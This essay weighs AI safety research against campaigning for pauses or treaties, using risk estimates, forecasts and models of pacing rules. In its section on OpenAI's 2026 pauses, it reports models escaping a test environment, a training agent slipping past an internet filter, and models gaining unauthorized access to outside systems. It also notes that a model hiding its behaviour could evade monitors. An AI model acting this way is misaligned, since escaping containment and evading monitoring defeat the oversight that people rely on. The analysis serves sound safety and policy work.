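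The two totals allow a rough estimate of how much extra safety research would reduce risk as much as moving one point of probability from Plan D to Plan A. Suppose that each doubling of research lowers risk by the same amount. Going from 200 researcher-years to a million takes about 12.3 doublings, and Lifland's risk estimate falls by 47 points between the two plans, so each doubling would lower risk by 3.8 points if research explained the entire difference. Moving one point of probability from D to A lowers total risk by 0.47 points. Lifland gives Plan D a 25% chance, so the same reduction would take about 81 extra researcher-years under Plan D.

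A campaign that uses 81 person-years of work therefore has to move more than one point to beat research. The estimate probably favors research, because Plan A also provides far more computing power for safety work and a takeoff of about six years instead of one. But the first doublings may well be worth more than the last, in which case fewer than 81 researcher-years would match the campaign.

Research also does nothing until companies use it. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' safety practices, in which the best company, Anthropic, scores 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use at any company would score 59%. These scores can't be converted into takeover risk, but closing the 24-point gap would require no new discoveries. The essay also quotes Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at the AI safety organization Redwood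 Research, who used to think that solving misalignment would take some brilliant insight. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, would remove much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite for.

Political will therefore affects the risk within each plan as well as which plan is followed. Suppose a new method would cut the risk under Plan D by a fifth if every company used it, but only companies accounting for half the risk do. The method then cuts the risk by a tenth. Persuading the rest to use it would cut the risk by another tenth, without further research or a move to a better plan. Leverage weighting can count that second tenth as an improvement within the scenario, because a company that keeps racing but adopts more of the 40 measures is still following Plan D.

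### Someone else's job

Specialists accused of neglecting political will can reply that other people could work on it. Shlegeris gave a version of this reply in 2023. He saw his job as technical research that would let AI developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, which left it to others to make it less likely that alignment techniques would come under great strain.

He said this while expressing regret for sounding so relaxed when he presented a plan that he thought carried a 10% to 20% chance of AI takeover. One reason he gave for his tone was that his job didn't require him to think about how unacceptable the situation was. He also thought it plausible that people worried about takeover should aim for enough coordination to bring the risk down to 1%, partly by having companies go slower at the end. He was describing his own role and didn't suggest that the other job mattered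 less.

The reply is good when applied to a single specialist. On the rough estimate above, an extra researcher-year under Plan D lowers total risk by about 0.007 points. To reduce risk as much by campaigning, the same person would have to move about 0.015 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A in a year. An engineer who has no contacts in government and dislikes meetings probably can't do that, but someone who has worked for a senator for ten years might be able to.

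The reply fails when everybody in a field uses it, because then there is no someone else. Suppose there are R researchers and C campaigners, and that each doubling of either group does a fixed amount of good, a for research and b for campaigning. One more researcher then adds an amount proportional to a/R, and one more campaigner adds an amount proportional to b/C. The field does best when these are equal, which means

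R / C = a / b

If doubling the number of researchers would do as much good as doubling the number of campaigners, the two groups should be the same size. In a field with 95 researchers and 5 campaigners, the next campaigner would then do 19 times as much good as the next researcher. Each of the 95 might still have been right to choose research, if there were fewer researchers when they started or if they were much better at research than at campaigning.

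American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, according to CeSIA's head. The figure comes from a 2025 estimate of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates by Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The essay proposes a ratio closer to one to one, or even three advocates for every researcher. By the formula, the present ratio is right if doubling the research would do 3.6 times as much good as doubling the advocacy. Three advocates per researcher is right if doubling the advocacy would do three times as much good as doubling the research. The head count isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth. Green-Lowe and the essay's author both have an interest in the answer, and the essay's author acknowledges his.

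If all 56 advocates became technical safety researchers, and were as good at it as the existing ones, a year of their work would do about as much good under Plan D as moving 0.7 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. Advocacy is a better use of their time if it moves more than that in a year. Many of them would make poor technical researchers, so the actual threshold is lower than 0.7 points.

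A funder can't use Shlegeris's reply, because someone who pays for both kinds of work decides whether the other kind gets done. A funder who uses leverage weighting will tend to turn down campaigns to raise political will, while the researchers they support go on assuming that somebody is doing that work.

Some signs suggest that this happens, though they come from people on one side of the argument. CeSIA's head reports that senior people often told him an institution was "already covered", which sometimes meant that one person had given one talk there in 2023. He also mentions that the Center for AI Policy, one of the few AI policy groups in Washington, didn't get funded, but he doesn't know the grantmakers' reasons and says they may have been good. A funder may reasonably turn down a campaign because it seems unlikely to succeed or likely to backfire, and that funder has at least considered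 the probability shift.

Supporting both kinds of work also makes a field less dependent on any one thing going right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticizes plans that fail if a single assumption is false, and lists eight conditions that Google's 2025 safety plan needs. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight would hold 43% of the time. An international slowdown also needs several conditions to hold, since governments have to agree, verify each other's compliance, and keep to the agreement for years. But research for Plan D can still help if negotiations fail, and an agreement can still give researchers more time if their work falls short.

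## Campaigning for a pause or a treaty: how far the odds can be moved

Leaving out an action's effect on the probability of hard scenarios matters only if someone can change that probability. People who work on AI safety have argued for years about how much they can slow AI down, and the argument has often depended on how many people are involved.

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez wrote that they used to encourage nearly all technical people who wanted to reduce AI risk to work on alignment. Now they thought more should try to "buy time", because delaying AI by a year gives every alignment researcher an extra year. They recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers do this, compared with about 20% at the time. Their examples were meetings with staff at AI companies, papers that showed theoretical dangers in real systems, and tests a company could use to detect when a model had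 become dangerous. They weren't mainly thinking of protests or treaties.

Wasil also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022). Linch commented that there were maybe 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to advance AI capabilities. Naively, buying time is then 100 times less efficient on average, so it makes sense only for someone about 100 times better at it than at research. Linch also strongly agreed with the essay intuitively, and asked how to reconcile that intuition with the estimate.

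### A day or a quarter of an hour

Suppose the 300 researchers are equally productive. A campaigner who delays AI by *d* days gives the field 300 × d/365 extra researcher-years. That equals the one researcher-year the campaigner could have contributed directly when

d = 365 / 300 ≈ 1.2 days

Another commenter, Emrik, reached the same answer using percentages. The field's output is the number of researchers times their rate of work times the time they have left, so raising any of the three by 0.3% has the same effect on output.

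Linch's figures can be used to estimate how long one campaigner can delay AI. If 30,000 people together produce a year's progress, a campaigner who cancels one person's work for a year delays AI by 1/30,000 of a year, or about 17 minutes. The break-even delay of 1.2 days is about 100 times as long.

Emrik calculated how much delay a campaigner needs to achieve, and Linch guessed how much a campaigner can achieve, so they can both be right. The important question is whether slowing AI requires a campaigner to offset the work of 30,000 people one at a time.

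Persuading engineers to quit is like that, and it may be even less effective than Linch's figure suggests. A company that loses one engineer can move another to the most important task, and if it is short of chips rather than engineers, it may hardly slow down. But a law needs the same number of votes in the US Senate whether it binds 3,000 engineers or 30,000. A company that decides to pause also stops a whole training run, however many people were working on it.

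Linch pointed out that resistance grows with the number of people who have a stake in AI. Companies would gladly adopt a cheap safety technique, but they don't want to hold off on building AI. Emrik agreed but answered that with more AI researchers, a good argument can reach more people and any rule has a larger effect. A bigger industry can pay more lobbyists, but a law doesn't necessarily become ten times harder to pass when the industry hires ten times as many people.

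### How much delay is worth a year of research

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 on other AI safety work, up from 100. The count is probably low, since its author agreed in the comments that some organizations were missing. With 600 researchers, the break-even delay falls to about 15 hours.

By contrast, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted about 519,000 AI development workers in the United States in March 2026. One person's share of a year's progress would then be one minute. CSET's figure is 17 times Linch's largely because it includes everyone who designs, trains, adapts or deploys AI systems. Somebody who adapts a model for an insurer's help desk does little to bring powerful AI closer. A result that changes so much with the definition of an AI worker is little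 help in deciding whether to campaign.

The break-even delay also depends on treating one extra day for 600 people as equal to 600 extra days for one person. Some research has to happen in sequence, because the result of one experiment determines which to try next, and for that work extra time is worth more than extra staff. Larsen and colleagues also suspect that the best researchers are 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, and they think a year of alignment research with the help of powerful AI could be worth 5 to 10 years without it. The table shows how each of these would change the break-even delay. The last two rows assume, for illustration, that 20 of the 600 researchers are each worth 50 of the others.

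| Assumption about the 600 researchers | Delay worth one researcher-year |
|---|---|
| All equal, and output rises in proportion to their number | 15 hours |
| Output rises with the square root of their number | 7 hours |
| The delay comes when AI makes research 5–10 times as productive | 1.5–3 hours |
| An ordinary researcher gives up the year | 5.5 hours |
| One of the best 20 gives up the year | 11.6 days |

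The best researchers therefore have to cause about 50 times as much delay as the others to justify leaving research. Larsen and colleagues drew the same conclusion and advised anyone likely to be among the best to stay in research. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, doubted that the rest would be much use as campaigners. He thought anyone the essay could persuade to switch was probably a poor fit for the harder kinds of coordination work.

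A campaigner is more likely to slightly raise the chance of a long delay than to cause a delay of exactly 15 hours. A two-year pause would give 600 researchers 1,200 researcher-years, so a campaigner breaks even by raising the probability of that pause by one part in 1,200, or about 0.08 percentage points, for each year of work. To break even, 100 campaigners would together have to raise it by more than eight percentage points a year.

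### Forecasts of a pause or a treaty

Forecasters think a strong treaty is unlikely. In June 2026, 29 forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030 at 5%. In August 2025, the Metaculus forecast for any treaty between them that controls or monitors AI development was 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. The forecast on a very similar question was 26% for 2030, but it came from only two people.

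These figures are estimates of how likely a treaty is, but a campaigner needs to know how much campaigning would change that likelihood. The forecasters presumably know that people are campaigning for a treaty, so the 5% already includes whatever they expect those campaigns to achieve. If campaigning can only help, they expect all the campaigning before 2030 to add roughly five percentage points at most. A much larger campaign than they expect could add more.

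Forecasts about voluntary pauses have had an interesting test. On a Metaculus question from 2024, 85 forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that one of three leading companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) would announce a safety pause in its large training runs before 2026. By early 2025, a play-money market listed beside *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause its capabilities research before 2027. OpenAI did pause much of its frontier training in 2026, though for weeks and not across all its research. One surprise doesn't make the forecasters wrong, since events with a 16% chance happen about one time in six. But it is a reason not to treat 5% as though it were zero. (The same market page also gave 5% to an international pause being in effect at the start of 2028.)

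### What campaigners say their money can buy

The boldest cost estimate comes from the leaders of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, put the chance of winning a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. They say they reached these figures "mostly by gut feeling".

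$50 million would fund 250 researchers for a year at $200,000 each. On the rough estimate used earlier for Plan D, where each doubling of research lowers the risk by 3.8 points, their work would cut total risk by about 1.1 points. If a ban is equivalent to Plan A, the campaign would have to raise the probability of a ban by 2.4 points to do as much good. If it had to spend $50 million a year for five years, it would need to raise that probability by 5.8 points. The guess of 10% is higher than both figures.

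However, a 10% chance of success is a 10-point shift in probability only if a ban had no chance without ControlAI's campaign. If a ban had a 5% chance anyway, the shift would be five points, which is slightly too small to justify five years of spending.

Miotti and colleagues also list six barriers. The group has to grow very fast without losing its culture, its estimates of what advertising buys have to be accurate, and it has to keep raising money. Superintelligence has to become a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries, the governments that champion a ban have to understand what it must cover, and the major powers have to join or be deterred. For the overall chance of success to be 10%, the group would need a 68% chance of overcoming each barrier, given success with the ones before it. If the chance at each barrier is 50%, the overall chance is 1.6%,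 and research is the better choice.

ControlAI's results so far are better evidence, but they show only that politicians will listen and that getting a meeting takes little staff time. In about five months, with roughly one staff member in Washington, it briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices. One person with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in Canada in half a year. In Britain, more than 110 lawmakers have backed its campaign statement, about half of those it briefed. But those lawmakers are asking the government for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than a worldwide ban, and nobody has yet asked them to give up economic growth or a military advantage.

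ControlAI expects to need less money than other political campaigns. In 2024, American campaigns over abortion cost roughly $400 million and those over legalizing marijuana $185 million. Miotti and colleagues argue that such campaigns cost so much because two opposing sides drive up spending, whereas almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence. Surely almost nobody does, but plenty of people doubt that it would kill them, and AI companies would lose enormous sums under a ban. If those companies spent heavily against it, ControlAI would face the kind of contest it assumed it would avoid when it set its small budget.

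A low-cost example is PauseAI UK, which organizes protests and costs at least £100,000 a year, according to a comment on *One year of PauseAI UK*. In another comment there, the chance that mass protest leads the British government to act before very powerful AI arrives, perhaps in early 2029, was estimated at 0.5%. This is the product of a 50% chance that the protests keep doubling in size, a 10% chance of an alarming incident, and a 10% chance that the government then responds. The commenter added that the estimate doesn't cover how much of this would be due to PauseAI or how much influence Britain would have over a treaty.

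Putting both of those at a tenth leaves 0.005 percentage points. Three years of PauseAI UK's costs would pay for about two researcher-years, which on the Plan D estimate do as much good as moving 0.03 points to Plan A. The campaign would therefore do a sixth as much good as the research. If both numbers were a quarter, it would break even. The result depends on two numbers that nobody has measured, which is typical of estimates for small campaigns.

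### Public support and expert alarm

Polls suggest that the public agrees with the campaigners. The wiki page *Pause Advocacy* reports that 64% of Americans support a pause until AI is proven safe, and that 97% in a 2025 Gallup poll agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. But people can agree with a pollster without caring much about the issue. Politicians care more about whether voters will remember it on election day, and according to its own plan, ControlAI still has to win that kind of attention. The polls are better evidence that supporting a pause wouldn't lose a politician many votes.

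Expert estimates of risk, such as Lifland's figures for takeover risk under each plan, indicate how much a switch to a safer plan would reduce the risk, but not how likely anyone is to bring about that switch. The economist Charles Jones argues in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would justify action on a large economic scale, because human life is so valuable. His argument supports a bigger total budget for safety, but it applies to both research and campaigning.

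Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but they say the political will to do so doesn't yet exist. They also warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective, so political will may achieve less if it arrives late.

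### The pauses at OpenAI

Better evidence came on August 18, 2026, when OpenAI, a leading AI company, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

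OpenAI gave two reasons. One was that its models had escaped a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

Then, on September 20, an AI agent in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet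 blocked* (2026) reports.

OpenAI attributes the pauses to incidents and its own tests. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that lawmakers and technology experts were also pressing AI companies to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. An entrepreneur quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said that researchers across the industry were worried too. A company would rather credit its own vigilance than its critics, so OpenAI's silence about campaigners is only weak evidence that they had no effect.

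Anthropic faced much the same public pressure as OpenAI, and its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Yet a few days before OpenAI's August statement, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. If public pressure had been the main cause of OpenAI's pause, Anthropic should have paused too. What each company knew about its own models seems a better explanation. The contrast isn't perfect, because Anthropic paused non-essential training after its incidents and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.

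Campaigners may have mattered more at an earlier stage. In 2022, Larsen and colleagues recommended projects including Beth Barnes's work on tests for dangerous capabilities, which grew into the evaluator METR. They hoped that a company would run such a test on a new model, see something frightening and slow down. OpenAI's response to the evidence about Astra came close to that. A company can't act on reaching a danger threshold unless it has already set one, and people worried about AI risk spent years arguing for such thresholds. How much credit they deserve for the pause depends on what OpenAI would have done after the July incident without any framework, which can't be checked.

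The pauses lasted only about 25 days in total. If every AI company had stopped for that long, 600 safety researchers would have gained about 41 researcher-years. But only OpenAI stopped, some of its work continued, and its rivals kept going, so the pauses may not have delayed powerful AI at all. The precedent could matter more. OpenAI told reporters that it expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, and it promises in a policy statement to push for international agreement on when and how development should slow or stop.

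### The White House accord

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, so a company can drop them when they become a burden.

Condon quotes Trump saying, days before the signing, that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. In the same week, though, he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. A government can apparently refuse a slowdown and still agree to cooperate on safety, which fits the forecasters' higher figure for a treaty that only monitors AI.

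The accord followed the summer's incidents, the companies' own calls for a slowdown, the meeting with Xi and several years of campaigning, so its timing doesn't show which of them produced it. How much it reduces risk will depend on whether companies keep to it when a rival pulls ahead.

### Whether a pause would help the wrong people

A successful pause could also do harm if only the careful companies stop, because less careful ones would catch up. In 2022, Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time. He and his co-authors guessed that the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors, so a short pause would shrink the lead without eliminating it. They preferred measures that slow everyone, such as audits that new companies would also have to pass. They were willing to accept some risk that the wrong company would win, because they thought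 most of the danger came from nobody knowing how to align powerful AI.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which kind of pause a campaign is likely to win. In the earlier illustration of AI held back until 2035, a well-run international agreement gained 0.098, while one country stopping alone lost 0.022. With those values, a campaign does good on average if any pause it causes has more than about an 18% chance of being international. Campaigners can raise that chance by asking for a pause that takes effect only when rivals join, but they may then get no pause at all.

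A pause in training also lets chips pile up and can end in a burst of rapid development. The essay *We're not ready* describes a pause that its author would, with little confidence, consider "a bad thing". In this example, a president imposes the pause by executive order, the next administration is likely to reverse it, enforcement is patchy, and hardware and algorithms keep improving throughout. Scher and colleagues' proposal addresses some of these problems by prohibiting dangerous research as well as requiring verification. But a stricter agreement takes more political will to pass, so the pause that is easiest to win may be the least useful. Campaigners who count any pause as a success could therefore win a harmful one.

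Others worry that safety research would stall without new models to study. Larsen and colleagues partly agreed. They distinguished delay in general from "end time", meaning extra time just before powerful AI arrives, when researchers can study near-final systems and have capable AI to help them. If research is 5 to 10 times as productive at that point, a one-month pause then is worth 5 to 10 months of delay today. OpenAI's August pause also suggests that a company can stop some work and continue the rest. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests of model behavior, and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to its new, more secure systems.

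All three objections have less force against a pause triggered by evidence of danger. Such a pause comes late, when researchers have capable systems to study. It can be short, which leaves less time for chips to accumulate. Rivals are also more likely to join if they can see the evidence and fear the same danger in their own models. OpenAI's pauses were triggered this way, and ended after the company had strengthened its safeguards.

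Such a rule works only if somebody notices the danger. In September, a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报. A model that hid its behavior better might not have set off any alarm, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons to choose tests that its models will pass. A trigger also does nothing to prevent a danger that first appears in the final, fatal system. People who expect that kind of failure want to stop before there is any proof.

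### When an attempt fails

A failed campaign may do more harm than a research project that finds nothing, which usually leaves the world as it was. In a comment on Akash's essay, Max Clarke argued that clumsy attempts to buy time could turn AI researchers against the whole subject and make later cooperation harder. He had already seen some of them express disdain for anyone who seemed to be slowing them down. Another commenter, RobertM, replied that technical work can backfire too, because research meant to make AI safe has often ended up advancing its capabilities. He gave OpenAI as the most obvious example.

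People disagree about whether existing protest groups do more good than harm. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Michael Dickens writes that peaceful protests probably help, and that he is more confident than a year earlier that a pause in frontier development is the best political outcome. A commenter under *Where I am donating in 2024* thinks PauseAI is probably harmful on balance, because it can't avoid actions that might one day badly backfire. Neither of them gives a measurement of how much the protests changed the odds.

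An estimate of how much a campaign lowers the hard scenario's probability should subtract the expected effect of a backfire. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of lowering that probability by 20 points and a 20% chance of provoking a backlash that raises it by 3 points. The expected fall is 1.0 point and the expected rise is 0.6, so on average the campaign lowers the probability by 0.4 points. If the chance of a backlash were above one in three, the campaign would on average make the hard scenario more likely.

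Leverage weighting would score this campaign at zero whether the chance of a backlash was 20% or 50%, so it couldn't distinguish a campaign worth funding from one worth stopping. Quiet work with company staff or regulators is probably less likely than mass advertising to cause a public backlash, but it's also less likely to make superintelligence an issue that decides elections.

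## Rules for pacing a fast takeoff: what delay buys

A campaign's value depends on both its chance of winning and the rule it would win. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of "pacing" AI, or controlling how soon it reaches new levels of capability. The AI Futures Project and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then proposed specific rules.

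### The rules on offer

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four rules that the US government could impose without waiting for other countries:

- a temporary pause on improving models, enforced by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research (perhaps 25%);
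- a ban on using AI models less than about nine months old to do AI research;
- a cap on the risk each company may create, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors making the estimates.

Companies would have to publish nearly all the work they do with the safety share. Regulators then wouldn't need to judge whether a project is about safety, because a company that used this share to make its models more capable would be giving its discoveries to competitors.

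These domestic rules are separate from the AI Futures Project's own Plan A, the recommendation in *AI 2040* that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. (Greenblatt used "Plan A" in 2025 for a category of futures, not a specific proposal.) The rules are closest to Plan C+, the slowdown backed by domestic regulation, and can't delay superintelligence nearly as long. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

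Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then democratic countries to coordinate on limits, and finally an attempt at global coordination. He doesn't want a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a speed limit instead. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model.)

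The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time several of these rules would gain, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Rule | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2–4 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days | 2–5 months |
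| Limit capability research to 15% of computing power | About a year |

For the waiting periods, the shorter figure is the delay to full automation of AI research, and the longer is the delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

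Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Of the rules in the table, only the 15% limit provides an extra year, and Larsen and Dean think even this most likely wouldn't prevent AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a longer-lasting international agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

### Danger per month and danger per step

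The value of a delay depends on where the danger comes from. The economist Li Gan specifies this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models a lab dividing its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. The lab's total computing power doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. This rise takes 18 months at full speed.

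Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. At any moment the danger is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of operating a model at capability F. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, and speed is the number of units gained per month. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of danger. Gan compares them to the risks of a mountain expedition, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch climbed.

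The overall chance of takeover is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. Suppose a lab crosses some range of capability in five months, with a state hazard of 0.02 per month and a step hazard of 0.10 for the whole range. If it learns nothing about safety on the way, H is 0.20 and the chance of takeover is 18%. If it takes ten months and still learns nothing, the state hazard adds up to 0.20 instead of 0.10 while the step hazard stays at 0.10, so H is 0.30 and the chance is 26%.

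Slowing down adds months of state hazard without removing any step hazard, so on its own it increases the risk. The exception is an early pause during which computing power keeps growing, as in the discussion of chips that pile up. Gan calculates that if safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares of computing power that delayed AI by a year would raise the chance of takeover by 5.4 percentage points. Limiting AI research to models at least 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule causes most of its delay late in the takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous.

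*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2026) similarly distinguishes risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with progress. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still isn't safe. A society that already has dangerous technology may do best to quickly develop whatever would protect it. But their model treats technology as a single quantity that can only advance faster or slower. A regulator can also change the direction of technology by moving computing power from capability research to safety research.

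### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose the lab pauses and afterwards continues exactly as it would have done. Gan shows that a short pause then reduces H, for each month it lasts, by

value of a month = m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. In Gan's scenario, the chance of takeover at full speed is 75%, so A is 1.386 at the start. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, a month of delay is worth 0.117. If the lab learned nothing, m would be zero and each month would simply add w.

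The chance of takeover depends heavily on how the lab uses the time. The table shows that chance after a 12-month pause at the start. The last two figures are Gan's, and the first two come from putting the relevant value of m into the same equations.

| Safety research during the pause | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 76% |
| All computing power serves customers | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 40% |
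| Capability research's 50% goes to safety as well | 15% |

(Gan assumes that even when all the computing power serves customers, a lab learns about safety at half the usual rate, for example by studying the models it has deployed.)

Under the same equations, a four-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share, would reduce the chance of takeover from 75% to 63%. A 60-day waiting period might add about four months of delay in total, but much of it would come after AI research was fully automated, when each extra month is more dangerous and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. If safety research stays at its usual share, the value of a one-month pause falls below zero at month 15.9 of the 18.

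The AI Futures Project suggested, as an example, that capping risk while staying ahead of China could cut the chance of takeover from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this as a 12-month pause and chose a value for the productivity of safety research that gives that result, so the 40% figure isn't evidence that a year's pause would work. The model is useful for working out what follows from such a judgment, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk.

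### Capping both the risk and the delay

A regulator may be unable to both cap monthly risk and stay ahead of China, because meeting the cap could take years if safety research turns out to be unproductive. Gan therefore looks for the lowest safety research productivity at which the regulator can do both. In the scenario, the hazard must not exceed 0.049 per month (about 1.6% for each of three companies), and no level of capability can be delayed by more than 12 months.

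Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the cap. Even if all the computing power went to safety research, building enough knowledge to meet the cap would take at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan fitted to the 40% figure. The takeoff can last at most 30 months, so if productivity is below about 0.57 of the fitted level (17.2 / 30), no policy can meet both the cap and the 30-month limit.

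Gan then describes a policy that comes close to this limit. For the first year, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research and capability stays the same. By the end of that year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original full-speed path a year late using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The other seven-eighths goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

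This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted level. At that minimum, the chance of takeover is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including all the value from the first two years. Gan compares the 8% with 75% at full speed, but the 75% assumes the fitted productivity. At 0.69 times that level, the same equations give about 88% at full speed, so the policy lowers the risk by about 80 percentage points rather than 67.

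Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the services lost by keeping the promises. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could have the lab learn for 7.5 months instead of 12 and leave customers a share of the computing power throughout the rest of the takeoff. Customers would lose 4.1% of five-year services, and the chance of takeover would again be 8%.

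All of this depends on early safety research still being useful for later models. If half the knowledge is lost as capability rises from 0 to 1, the policy needs safety research to be more productive than the fitted value. The cap alone is weak protection, because a hazard that stayed at the cap for all 30 months would mean a 77% chance of takeover. The policy lowers that chance to 8% because its hazard is far below the cap for most of that time.

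### More safety research at full speed

In a companion paper, Gan considers a lab that does extra safety research but still reaches every level of capability on its original date. The lab does this by moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about 2.1 months' worth at the average rate.

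This cuts the chance of takeover from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases H falls by nearly half. Among the rules Gan tested at the same cost to customers, the best one that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better.

Leverage weighting would correctly score a rule that moves some of customers' computing power to safety research, because the rule makes a full-speed takeoff safer without changing how long it lasts. A campaign for a slowdown that takes as much from customers may achieve little more than this rule, so safety does not necessarily require delay.

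But the comparison depends on how the lab uses its computing power. Gan starts with 50% of it in capability research and finds that above about 64%, slowing that research becomes the better way to free computing power for safety. In one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Based on those accounts, some of the computing power for safety should come from capability research, which would slow development.

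### When delay and research help each other

Amodei says slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so extra time is now valuable. In Gan's terms, m was close to zero in 2023 and has since risen.

This suggests that delay and research make each other more valuable, but in the two-scenario example the research and the campaign made each other less valuable. Gan's equations can produce both results. The next table applies them to different levels of research productivity, keeping the danger of the models fixed. The pause lasts a year, starts at the beginning, and leaves safety research at its usual share.

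| Productivity of safety research | Chance of takeover at full speed | With a year's pause | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0 |
| Half the fitted level | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| Fitted level | 75% | 40% | 35 |
| Twice the fitted level | 32% | 6% | 26 |

If productivity starts at half the fitted level, doubling it alone gains 19 points and pausing alone gains 13, but doing both gains 54, more than the sum of 32. If productivity starts at the fitted level, doubling it alone gains 43 points and pausing alone gains 35, but doing both gains 69, less than the sum of 78.

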